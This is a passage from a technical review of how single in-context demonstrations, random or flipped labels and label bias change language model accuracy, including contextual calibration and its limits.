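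Each percentage is the share of answers that the judge accepted, and the judge saw the same example as the model it was judging. An example could therefore raise the score by making the judge more lenient, without improving any answers. The judge's agreement with human annotators was only fair. The table is good evidence that a single example can change a published score greatly, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of the answers.

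In machine translation, the choice of example can greatly affect the score. *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested 100 single examples with XGLM, a multilingual base model with 7.5 billion parameters, and found differences of up to 20 BLEU points. For German to English, the best example gave a score of 32.1 and the worst, in which the two sentences were not translations of each other, gave 1.1, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by sampling noise.

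It is less clear how often a single example ruins the translations. Agrawal and colleagues report a mean of 34.1 BLEU with a standard deviation of about 1 point for a pool of 100 examples, and a mean of 30.0 with a standard deviation of 9.6 for a pool of 1,000. The results for the larger pool would fit one in which roughly one example in six ruins the translations. But 100 examples drawn at random from such a pool would almost certainly include several of these, so the two pools probably differed in more than size.

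Agrawal and colleagues also tested their best examples on fresh data, a check that Schoch and Ji's one-shot scores would need. They chose one example for each language direction by its score on a development set, then used it to translate a separate test set. The one-shot prompts averaged 27.8 BLEU over four directions, nearly matching the 28.0 for prompts with 16 random examples. These comparisons had no zero-shot baseline, so they show how much results vary between examples but not how much one example gains over zero-shot prompting.

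### Is an example good in itself?

If some examples were simply better than others, a user could find a good one once and reuse it everywhere. Schoch and Ji tested something close to this with Llama 2 13B on QNLI. They averaged the accuracies associated with each example across different shuffles and positions, which gave a mean μₑ for example e. To compare examples from different draws, they converted each mean into a z-score,

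z = (μₑ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages within the draw. They then took the six examples with the highest scores and the six with the lowest, and ran the shuffling procedure again on each set and on randomly chosen examples.

Accuracy stayed at about the zero-shot level with one or several low-scoring examples in the prompt. High-scoring examples consistently beat zero-shot, and their order made little difference. But when the prompt contained more than one example, the random sets had the highest average accuracy, although their results varied far more. Schoch and Ji had expected the high-scoring examples to do best and call this a negative result. They suggest a possible trade-off between accuracy and stability.

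The low scorers also did no harm on their own, which is odd because the main experiment had produced many one-shot scores below zero-shot. One explanation is that the z-score comes mostly from prompts with several examples, so it measures how an example performs alongside others. An example that misleads the model when used alone may be harmless as one of twelve.

The score may also depend on luck. If it uses the accuracy measured when an example is added to the prompt, an example that the shuffles often placed early would score lower, because short prompts did worse on average. Over 20 shuffles, an example's average position would vary by about 1.3 places by chance. Comparing the accuracy just before and just after each example is added would remove most of this effect. Research on the value of training data, which inspired the method, uses such differences.

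High-scoring examples may resemble one another, so six of them add little to what one supplies. This could explain why the random sets did well, but Schoch and Ji did not test it, and their experiment covers only one model and one dataset.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define an example's usefulness as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, given the other examples in the prompt and the population of test questions. If the prompt has no other examples, this equals the one-shot gain, G(e). Under this definition, a correct example can have negative usefulness, and the same example can help on one set of questions and hurt on another.

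Qiu and colleagues put 32 labelled film reviews in the prompt, then replaced some with versions edited to reverse the sentiment and corrected the labels to match. For instance, a review that begins "I can't say" and goes on to call the film wonderful is labelled negative. Even though the labels were correct, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the zero-shot level. Qiu and colleagues suggest that many negated sentences lead the model to treat the test review as negated too. This effect may depend on a pattern across many examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a single edited review would have the same effect.

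The video results for single examples are similar. S1 was the best of the five on NExT-QA but lowered the score on MSVD-QA. Ahmad and colleagues note that examples with long answers encourage long answers, which suits the multi-word references in NExT-QA but not the single-word references in MSVD-QA. S4, however, was the worst on both datasets.

Translation examples seem to remain more useful when the task changes. Agrawal and colleagues found that examples that worked well in one direction, such as German to English, tended to work well in the other. The best ones were accurate translations in which most words had a counterpart in the other language. Subject matter still had some effect. On medical, legal, computing and religious texts, translations made with the best single example from the same field scored 1.4 BLEU points higher on average than those made with the best one from the news.

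Even a very bad example does much less damage when the prompt also contains a good one. When Agrawal and colleagues put their worst German–English example before the best one, the score was 31.4, only slightly below the 32.1 for the best example alone. The score was 25.5 when the worst example came last, next to the test sentence.

Bad examples are easier to recognise than the best ones. *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation* (2023) measured how several features of single examples correlated with translation quality. Some correlations were statistically significant, but all were weak, and no feature reliably identified the best example. When the examples came from a high-quality pool, the results were similar whichever one the prompt contained. A user can therefore gain a lot by removing mismatched or careless examples, but may gain little by searching for the best of the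 rest.

### Do the differences persist in larger models?

Schoch and Ji could not test models above 13 billion parameters on their hardware. They expect their result to hold for larger models because it was consistent across the sizes they tested. The largest of their eight models is about 80 times the size of the smallest, but all eight are base models from 2023 or earlier. Noise would also look consistent across sizes, because every model answered the same small number of questions.

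The translation study provides some support. Its model, GLM-130B, has 130 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest model in Schoch and Ji's experiment. One example gave worse translations than none in many cases, and even on average.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports losses in newer models on AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four categories. Dwivedi and Soni tested five models on 200 articles, with one fixed selection of examples for each prompt length. A single example lowered the F1 score of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.907 to 0.757 and that of Llama 4 Scout from 0.877 to 0.695, but raised that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.525 to 0.865. Gemini Flash Lite's score rose by about 1 point and GPT-4o-mini's fell by about 2, but these two changes could easily be noise with so few articles. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a difference of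 4 or 5 points would take at least 700.

The choice of test articles can't explain losses as large as 15 and 18 points, but the choice of example could. Dwivedi and Soni sort the models into four types by how they respond to examples, and treat the fall in Llama 3.3 70B's score as a property of that model. But they tested only one selection of examples at each prompt length, so they can't tell whether the model reacts badly to single examples in general or only to this one. Scout's score went from 0.695 with one example to 0.820 with two and back to 0.704 with three, which they take as a sign that the particular examples matter. Their answer extractor also accepts the first category name it finds, so it would misread a reply that mentions business before giving world news as the answer.

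For the leading models of mid-2026, the best evidence comes from prompts with four examples. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models whether 198 portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. The study repeated the test five times, with a different set of four labelled portraits in the prompt each time. GPT-5.5 scored between 72.3% and 89.0% across the sets of examples. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% but scored only 84.5% with one set. Claude Fable 5 varied less, averaging 91.9% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

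Not all of this variation comes from the examples. Kim and colleagues ran some models twice with the same prompt and found that answers changed even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them repeatable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, different examples changed 6.8% of answers and a rerun changed 1.5%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 11.4% and 9.1%, so most of its instability had little to do with the examples. The set of portraits also changed slightly from one run to the next. Most studies of demonstrations don't rerun the same prompt as a control. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), for example, tests models of up to 235 billion parameters with ten fixed selections of examples at every prompt length, including prompts with one example. But it samples only one answer for each prompt, so its standard deviations mix the effect of the examples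 with randomness in the model's output.

Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. In the portrait test, Gemma 4 31B changed its answer at least once on 29% of the portraits, but its accuracy varied by only 0.9 points between selections because the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

Sensitivity to the choice of examples does not fall steadily as models grow. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sets of examples on each of several tasks, with 8 to 28 examples per prompt and 500 test questions. It reports that larger models tend to be more stable. The standard deviation between sets fell from 2.5 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.6 for the largest, but in the Llama 3 family it rose from 2.0 points at 1 billion parameters to 3.9 at 8 billion. It was 2.6 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.0 for GPT-5 nano. The lower figures may be mostly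 noise. If two prompts differ in correctness on 20% of the 500 questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

On some tasks the choice of examples hardly matters. *S-GRADES* (2026) scored student essays using three random selections of examples and measured agreement with the reference grades on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard deviation across selections was 0.005 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.010 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.011 for Llama 4 Scout, the model whose score varied widely on news articles. Three selections are not many, but the contrast suggests that sensitivity to the choice of examples depends on the combination of model, task and prompt, and that model size alone predicts it poorly.

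The newer results therefore support part of Schoch and Ji's expectation. The choice of examples still affects much larger models, and a single example can still lower their scores. None of these experiments measures how often one example lowers scores in the strongest current models. Measuring this would require testing dozens of single examples, each on thousands of questions, against a zero-shot prompt with the same wording.

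## Experiments that replace the labels with random ones

Replacing one example with another, as Schoch and Ji did, changes both the text and the label. An experimenter can separate their effects by keeping the text and changing only the label. If a model learns from an example how inputs relate to labels, then labelling the negative review "I want those two hours back" as positive should make the model worse at judging other reviews. Min and colleagues found that random labels reduced performance surprisingly little. Later papers cite this result as evidence about single examples, but nearly all of the prompts in the study contained 16 examples.

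### Sixteen demonstrations with random labels

Min and colleagues tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters: GPT-2 Large, MetaICL, GPT-J, two models from the fairseq family and GPT-3. MetaICL is GPT-2 Large trained further on prompts that contain demonstrations. The other five are base models.

They scored each model in two ways. Direct scoring, the usual method, picks the label that is most probable given the review. Channel scoring picks the label that makes the review most probable. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that a perfect model would give the same answers either way, but real models often don't.

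Min and colleagues ran tests on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they drew 16 demonstrations at random and compared a prompt with no demonstrations, one with gold labels and one with random labels. They chose each random label with equal probability from the permitted answers, including the correct one. They repeated this with five draws of demonstrations, but had the resources for only three draws and six datasets with GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model.

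Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with gold labels. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL's scores fell by less than one point. The classification scores are macro-F1, the average of each label's F1 score, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

Random labels are a milder test than wrong ones because some are correct by chance: about eight of the 16 demonstrations in a task with two labels. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain over zero-shot prompting in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice. Its classification score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no demonstrations.

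Part of the drop in performance from random labels came from their proportions, because giving every label an equal chance makes rare labels look common. When Min and colleagues drew random labels in their true proportions, the drop under channel scoring shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J and from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL.

They concluded that the models had already learned how inputs relate to labels during training, much as Reynolds and McDonell had argued for translation, so demonstrations could help even when their labels were wrong.

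### Removing the other parts of a demonstration

To find out what did help, Min and colleagues removed other parts of the demonstrations for nine of the datasets. The table applies their changes to the film review example. The news sentence and the random word are invented.

| Version | What the prompt shows | What it still conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | "I want those two hours back." / positive | Format, kind of input, label space |
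| Outside text | "The council approved the new bridge." / positive | Format, label space |
| Random word | "I want those two hours back." / lantern | Format, kind of input |
| Inputs only | "I want those two hours back." | Kind of input |
| Labels only | positive | Label space |

Replacing the inputs with sentences from news articles lowered performance by 3 to 16 points beyond the loss from random labels in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, all but MetaICL with direct scoring. Min and colleagues suggest that inputs that resemble the test input make the task more like predicting ordinary text, where neighbouring passages tend to be of the same kind.

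Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring but by at most 2 with channel scoring. This makes sense because direct scoring requires the model to predict a label, so seeing the permitted labels helps, while channel scoring only requires it to predict the input.

Prompts with only inputs or only labels did about as well as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Keeping inputs and labels paired helped even when both were random. With direct scoring, MetaICL kept 95% of its classification gain when the demonstrations paired random news sentences with random labels. In another test, all 16 demonstrations repeated the test question, each with a random label. These prompts did much worse than most other versions, perhaps because the repeated text looked like a divider between examples.

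Models sometimes did worse with demonstrations than without them. GPT-J with direct scoring fell below its zero-shot level in multiple choice when the demonstration inputs came from news articles. More surprisingly, the larger fairseq model with channel scoring did significantly better in classification with no demonstrations than with 16 correct ones. With direct scoring, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much there.

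### The smallest prompt had four demonstrations

Min and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, using MetaICL for classification and GPT-J for multiple choice. The smallest number they report results for is four, which clearly worked better than none. Random labels generally lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points regardless of the number of demonstrations, but the drop was 4.4 points for classification with four. They attribute this larger drop to the high variance of results from so few demonstrations.

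Schoch and Ji nevertheless cite Min and colleagues for the claim that one demonstration beats none even with a random label, and say their own one-shot results contradict it. The two studies are compatible, because Min and colleagues measured the average effect of four or more demonstrations, while Schoch and Ji measured how the effect of one varies. A benefit from 16 demonstrations does not imply that one helps, even on average.

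The result for four demonstrations may also not hold for one. Min and colleagues found that much of the benefit under direct scoring came from seeing the set of possible labels. In a task with two labels, a single demonstration shows only one of them, while four randomly labelled demonstrations include both 87.5% of the time and 16 almost always do.

### What a random label means in a single demonstration

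With one demonstration, a random label is either right or wrong, so we can calculate its average effect from the other two cases. Suppose the task has C possible labels. Let A_gold be the accuracy with the correct label and A_wrong the average accuracy over the C − 1 wrong ones. A label drawn with equal chances is correct with probability 1/C, so

A_random = (1/C) × A_gold + (1 − 1/C) × A_wrong.

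Subtracting this from A_gold gives

A_gold − A_random = (1 − 1/C) × (A_gold − A_wrong).

With two labels, a random label is correct half the time, so the accuracy gap between gold and random labels is half the gap between gold and wrong ones. If accuracy is 70% with the gold label and 64% with the wrong one, it averages 67% with random labels. Reporting only the 3-point gap between gold and random would make the label seem half as important as it is.

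The average can also hide harm. If zero-shot accuracy is 66%, a random label raises accuracy by 1 point on average, but the half of prompts with a correct label gain 4 points and the half with a wrong label lose 2. With four possible labels, a random label is wrong three times out of four, so the same accuracies average to 65.5%, which is below zero-shot.

This calculation has no simple equivalent for 16 demonstrations, because a prompt with 16 random labels almost always contains a mixture of right and wrong ones, which one demonstration cannot provide. With two possible labels, between 5 and 11 of the 16 are correct about 92% of the time, and all 16 are wrong in only one of every 65,536 prompts on average.

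### One demonstration with a correct or wrong label

Krishna Kumar (2025) published the figures needed for this calculation in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. The experiment compared zero-shot accuracy with accuracy after one, two, four or eight demonstrations whose labels were either correct or systematically wrong. It used eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The table gives the eight models' average accuracy on the five tasks, out of eight, that have two labels. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

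| Task | Zero-shot | One, correct label | One, wrong label | One, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 81.8 | 86.7 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 82.5 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 71.7 | 62.7 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 57.9 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 73.1 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 51.2 | 54.6 | 60.6 | 57.6 |

On average, one randomly labelled demonstration beat none on four of the five tasks, but the results for individual models were split almost evenly. The average score with a random label was above the zero-shot score in 22 of the 40 combinations of model and task, and below it in 18. With a correct label, one demonstration beat none in only 25 combinations.

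Using a wrong label instead of a correct one made little difference on four of the tasks. The clearest case is Llama 3.2 3B on MRPC, where accuracy fell from 67.6% to 33.6% with a correct label and 33.5% with a wrong one. About two-thirds of the pairs in this dataset are paraphrases, so the model may have switched from nearly always answering "similar" to nearly always answering "different".

On ETHOS, models scored an average of 6 points higher with wrong labels than with correct ones. Two models accounted for most of this difference. Gemma 3 1B scored 42.5% with a correct label and 71.0% with a wrong one. A wrong label is unlikely to help a model do the task better than a correct one, so the cause is more plausibly another property of the prompt, such as which of the two labels it displays.

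Correct labels mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew. Across the five tasks, correct labels did 0.4 points worse than wrong ones with one demonstration, but 4.9 points better with two, 12.1 with four and 23.4 with eight. A single demonstration leaves the rule ambiguous, so a wrong label matters less than when eight wrong ones form a consistent pattern.

The other three tasks have three or four labels, and Krishna Kumar always replaced a given label with the same wrong one. To calculate a random-label average, we would have to assume that the other wrong labels have the same effect. With one demonstration, the gap between correct and wrong labels was largest on AG News, where it averaged 4.3 points and reached 13.3 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

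The zero-shot comparisons have some weaknesses. Krishna Kumar left out answers that matched no label, which made up 12% of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's zero-shot answers on IMDB. The software also limited zero-shot prompts to 512 tokens by cutting text from the beginning, so a prompt with a long review could lose its instruction. Prompts with demonstrations could have 2,048 tokens, and this difference may explain some of the gain on IMDB. Prompts with correct and wrong labels had the same limit, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

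Krishna Kumar drew new demonstrations at random for each test question, so few of them would have closely resembled it. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how such resemblance affects eight models with up to 40 billion parameters. On tasks that the models could recognise, random labels did little harm when none of the demonstrations resembled the test question. But accuracy fell when one of six demonstrations was the test question itself with a wrong label. The smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while the larger ones relied more on what they had learned in training.

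Zhao and colleagues also report that one correctly labelled demonstration clearly beat an instruction with no demonstration. They removed the instruction when they added the demonstration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding a demonstration. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the most probable of all possible tokens, so much of the improvement may come from showing the model the answer format.

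### Where random labels did more damage

Min and colleagues acknowledged that their averages hid some larger effects. The largest was on financial_phrasebank, a set of financial news sentences labeled positive, neutral or negative. Giving the 16 demonstrations random labels lowered GPT-J's score on it by nearly 14 points.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a much larger loss with the same model, dataset and number of demonstrations. GPT-J's accuracy was 71.0% with correct labels, 20.2% with random ones and 29.6% with no demonstrations. The size of the loss depends partly on the scoring. Min and colleagues' breakdown by dataset used channel scoring and macro-F1, while the 51-point loss comes from direct scoring and accuracy. In macro-F1, the loss in that same experiment is 36 points.

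Label proportions probably explain part of this loss too. When the experimenters shuffled the correct labels among the 16 demonstrations, which preserves their proportions, accuracy was 44.8%, about halfway between the results for correct and random labels. But shuffling also leaves more labels correct by chance when one label is common, so it does not isolate the effect of proportions.

The study covered 17 classification datasets and varied the share of correct labels among the 16 demonstrations. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percent of labels that were wrong, or about 31 points from all correct to all wrong. On one hate speech dataset it fell by 0.815 points per percent, while on some datasets it rose slightly. The effect was usually small where the model could hardly do the task even with correct labels.

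To compare tasks, the study divides the benefit of correct labels over random ones by their benefit over no demonstrations:

(A_gold − A_random) / (A_gold − A₀).

A ratio of 0 means random labels work as well as correct ones, and a ratio of 1 means they work no better than no demonstrations. But the study limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, which hides cases where random labels do worse than no demonstrations. On SST-2, GPT-J scored 90.3% with correct labels, 53.6% with random labels and 75.5% with no demonstrations. The ratio is about 2.5, which the limit reduces to 1.

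Such harm was common in the full results, which cover 33 combinations of model and dataset for GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, excluding a duplicate row. In 13 of them, the model was less accurate with 16 randomly labelled demonstrations than with none, and in eight it was less accurate with correctly labelled demonstrations than with none. Accuracy can exaggerate this harm on imbalanced datasets. For example, GPT-J scored 89.5% on one hate speech dataset with no demonstrations, but its macro-F1 was 47.2%, the same as it would get by always giving the most common label.

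The experimenters also varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16 on eight of the datasets. Label correctness mattered more as the number grew, which agrees with Krishna Kumar's results on newer models. It mattered less with channel scoring or when the prompt described the task in more detail.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. They measured accuracy and the average log probability of the correct label, which can change even when accuracy does not. With the maximum number of demonstrations, random labels lowered the average log probability by 0.51 for Llama 2 70B on SST-2. A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 90% to 54%, which would still count as correct in a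 task with two labels.

Kossen and colleagues drew random labels from the training data, which kept the true proportions on average. Wherever correctly labelled demonstrations beat guessing, random labels almost always gave worse probabilities than correct ones. They think Min and colleagues missed much of this effect because they measured only the final answers, mostly used 16 demonstrations, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters and included tasks on which the models were close to guessing.

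In another experiment, they showed the models private messages between two of the researchers and asked which of the two had written each one. No model could have seen this task in training. Nearly all the models did better than chance after seeing labelled messages. The labels must have provided the information, since the format and the two names alone would not reveal who wrote what.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) likewise argues that earlier studies used too few demonstrations to show how much random labels can reduce accuracy. Its theory predicts that accuracy can rise and then fall as demonstrations with random labels are added, and Lin and Lee observed the fall in several models, including GPT-4.

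### Flipped labels and model size

Unlike random labels, flipped labels give a model a consistent rule to follow, because every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". If the experimenter still scores answers against the true labels, a model that ignores the flip keeps its usual accuracy, A, and a model that follows it perfectly scores 1 − A.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by researchers at Google, tested flipped labels with 16 demonstrations per label (32 in total for a two-label task) and 100 test questions per dataset. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so its accuracy fell about 84% of the way to that score. The base GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not clearly below it, and the smaller models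 in other families changed little.

The Google researchers conclude that the ability to follow flipped labels emerges as models grow. That would make their results consistent with those of Min and colleagues, whose largest model was the base version of GPT-3. Random labels may have done little harm in those 2022 experiments partly because the models were poor at following labels that conflicted with their training.

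Instruction tuning also affects how models respond to flipped labels. With flipped labels, the accuracy of PaLM, a family of Google base models, fell to as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Instruction tuning appears to have made these models rely more on the labels' usual meaning. It does not always stop a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 did so even though it had also been trained further to follow instructions.

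The Google researchers also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Flan-PaLM scored close to zero on most datasets with one demonstration per label, but not with two or more. The researchers suspect the model was answering in words other than "foo" and "bar". Even two demonstrations in total may therefore be too few for a model to learn unfamiliar labels.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. In their tests, small models changed their predictions too. With enough flipped demonstrations, models could predict the flipped labels better than chance, but they remained less certain than with normal labels. As the number of demonstrations grew, this gap levelled off and did not close. Instructions that explained the flip helped at first but made no difference once there were many demonstrations.

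Krishna Kumar's results also suggest that size is not the only factor in how closely a model follows flipped labels. With eight flipped demonstrations, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.4% on SST-2 and 41.1% on IMDB, both below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3, with more than 20 times as many parameters, had stayed near chance with 32 demonstrations, although that figure is an average over more tasks. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.4% and 48.4%, so it followed the flipped labels less closely than the base version, as Flan-PaLM had.

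Krishna Kumar concludes the opposite, that models of this size cannot override the usual meaning of labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every test. But this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

Among the Gemma 3 models in the same experiment, the effect of flipping the labels did not rise steadily with model size. Over the five tasks with two labels, eight flipped demonstrations lowered accuracy, compared with eight correct ones, by an average of 21.0 points at 1 billion parameters, 10.1 at 4 billion and 24.8 at 12 billion. With one demonstration, the gap for the 12-billion-parameter model was only 1.4 points.

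## How the label of a single example shifts the answers

A single demonstration shows only one of a task's labels, so the model may favour that label for every test question, even when the demonstration is labelled correctly. This is a form of label bias, a tendency to prefer one answer regardless of the input.

Suppose a model gives a mildly positive film review a 60% chance of being positive and an enthusiastic one 90%. Suppose also that adding the demonstration "I want those two hours back", correctly labelled negative, halves the odds of "positive" (its probability divided by that of "negative") for every review. For the mild review, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, a probability of 43%, so the answer changes to "negative". For the enthusiastic review, they fall from 9 to 4.5, a probability of 82%, so the answer stays "positive". The demonstration changes only borderline answers, always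 from "positive" to "negative". This lowers accuracy if the model was well balanced before, but can raise it if the model had been labelling too many reviews positive.

### Why GPT-3 sometimes lost accuracy

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used label bias to explain why GPT-3 sometimes did worse with one demonstration than with none. (They are a different team from Zhao, Fu and colleagues, who studied copied labels.) They tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3, and averaged each score over five random selections of demonstrations.

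"Calibrate Before Use" describes three biases in how language models answer. Majority label bias is the tendency to give answers that are common in the prompt, recency bias is the tendency to give answers that appear near its end, and common token bias is the tendency to give words that were common in the training data. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

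In a prompt with several examples, the majority and recency biases can favor different labels. When the prompt held three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, so the recency bias was stronger. A one-shot prompt has only one label, which is both the most common and the most recent, so both biases favor it.

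Zhao and colleagues attribute the one-shot losses to the model frequently repeating the demonstration's label, but they don't report how frequently. We can make a rough estimate. Suppose the model repeats the label on a share r of the questions and otherwise keeps its zero-shot accuracy, A₀. If the task has C equally common labels, the repeated label is right 1/C of the time, so

A₁ = (1 − r) × A₀ + r/C.

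On DBPedia, one demonstration lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, which would require r to be about 35%. On AG News, which has four labels, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 33.0%, which would require r to be about 59%. The true values of r would be higher if the demonstration also helped in some other way.

The formula also shows why the number of labels matters. A model that always repeats the example's label is wrong 13 times out of 14 on DBPedia, but only half the time on a balanced task with two labels. With one example, this model lost accuracy on all four classification tasks with three or more labels and gained on both tasks with two. However, its zero-shot accuracy on those two tasks was close to chance, so it had little accuracy to lose.

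### Measuring the bias with an empty question

If the bias is much the same for every question, an experimenter can measure it once and remove it. Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration. It works as follows:

1. Keep the prompt, including the demonstration, but replace the test question with an empty input such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
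3. For each real test question, divide the probability of each label by the one recorded for that label.
4. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and choose the highest.

Suppose the model gives the empty input 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative", where an unbiased model would give 0.5 for each. A real review then gets 0.7 and 0.3, so the uncorrected answer is "positive". Dividing these by the empty-input probabilities gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Dividing each result by their sum, 2.375, gives corrected probabilities of about 0.37 and 0.63. Correcting for the model's bias toward "positive" therefore changes the answer to "negative".

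With two labels, this amounts to moving the threshold for answering "positive". The model must now give "positive" a probability above 80%, where 50% was enough before. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model could distinguish positive from negative reviews, but the usual 50% threshold was wrong for that prompt.

To reduce the influence of any one empty input, they averaged the probabilities from three: "N/A", no text at all, and a marker that stands for a hidden word. On film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 74.2% with "N/A" alone and 79.0% with all three. The word "the" gave 69.1%, and a string of random letters gave 79.3%.

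The method requires the model's probabilities but no labelled data beyond the demonstration. If every test question has the same demonstration, the experimenter measures the bias only once, which takes little computation. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the computation can become prohibitive when the demonstrations change with each question.

### Scores before and after the correction

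The table shows accuracy for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, with the number of labels in brackets. CB is the same kind of task as RTE. In TREC, the model sorts questions by the type of answer they need.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Gain | Corrected zero-shot | Corrected one-shot | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 57.2 | 67.3 | +10.1 | 71.4 | 79.1 | +7.7 |
| RTE (2) | 44.8 | 49.6 | +4.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | +0.9 |
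| CB (3) | 44.6 | 33.8 | −10.8 | 50.0 | 33.0 | −17.0 |
| AG News (4) | 44.7 | 33.0 | −11.7 | 63.2 | 59.6 | −3.6 |
| TREC (6) | 31.0 | 24.3 | −6.7 | 38.8 | 36.8 | −2.0 |
| DBPedia (14) | 36.0 | 25.9 | −10.1 | 38.7 | 61.6 | +22.9 |

The correction raised one-shot accuracy on five of the six tasks, by as much as 35.7 points on DBPedia. Zhao and colleagues report that it removed the drop from zero-shot to one-shot on three of four tasks, which is true if we compare corrected one-shot scores with uncorrected zero-shot scores. But the correction raised the zero-shot scores too. When both are corrected, one demonstration still lowers accuracy on all four tasks except DBPedia. (Zhao and colleagues list SST-2 among the four, but its score rose from zero-shot to one-shot, so they probably meant CB.)

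Label bias therefore seems to explain much of the loss on AG News and TREC, but perhaps not all of it. The result for CB is less reliable because its test set has only 56 questions and the uncorrected one-shot scores had a standard deviation of 16.6 points across demonstrations.

One demonstration improved the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all six tasks, by an average of 22 points. With the correction, the average gain fell to 12 points, mostly because zero-shot accuracy rose. On DBPedia, for instance, one demonstration raised accuracy from 22.0% to 79.3%, but the correction alone raised it to 59.7% with no demonstration.

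The correction can also turn a one-shot gain into a loss. On SST-2, one demonstration raised GPT-2's accuracy from 60.0% to 66.7% without the correction, but lowered it from 82.0% to 73.0% with the correction.

If label bias caused most of the differences between demonstrations, removing it should bring their scores closer together. For the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation fell on five of the six tasks, including a drop from 6.0 to 1.4 points on TREC. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, it fell on only three tasks and rose on the others. These standard deviations are imprecise because there were only five selections per task.

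### When "N/A" is not neutral

Contextual calibration assumes that the model has no reason to prefer either label for an empty input such as "N/A". In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that this assumption often fails. On sentiment tasks, correcting GPT-J with "N/A" made it favour "positive", presumably because the model treats "N/A" as slightly negative.

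An empty input also misses any bias that comes from the subject of the test questions. When Fei and colleagues asked GPT-J whether random words from a collection of tweets were hateful, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%. With random English words, it had no preference. They therefore replaced "N/A" with random words from the test texts. On three tweet datasets with eight demonstrations, this raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 50.8 to 64.2, while the "N/A" correction lowered it to 48.4. With no demonstrations, the "N/A" correction lowered the score from 56.0 to 30.9.

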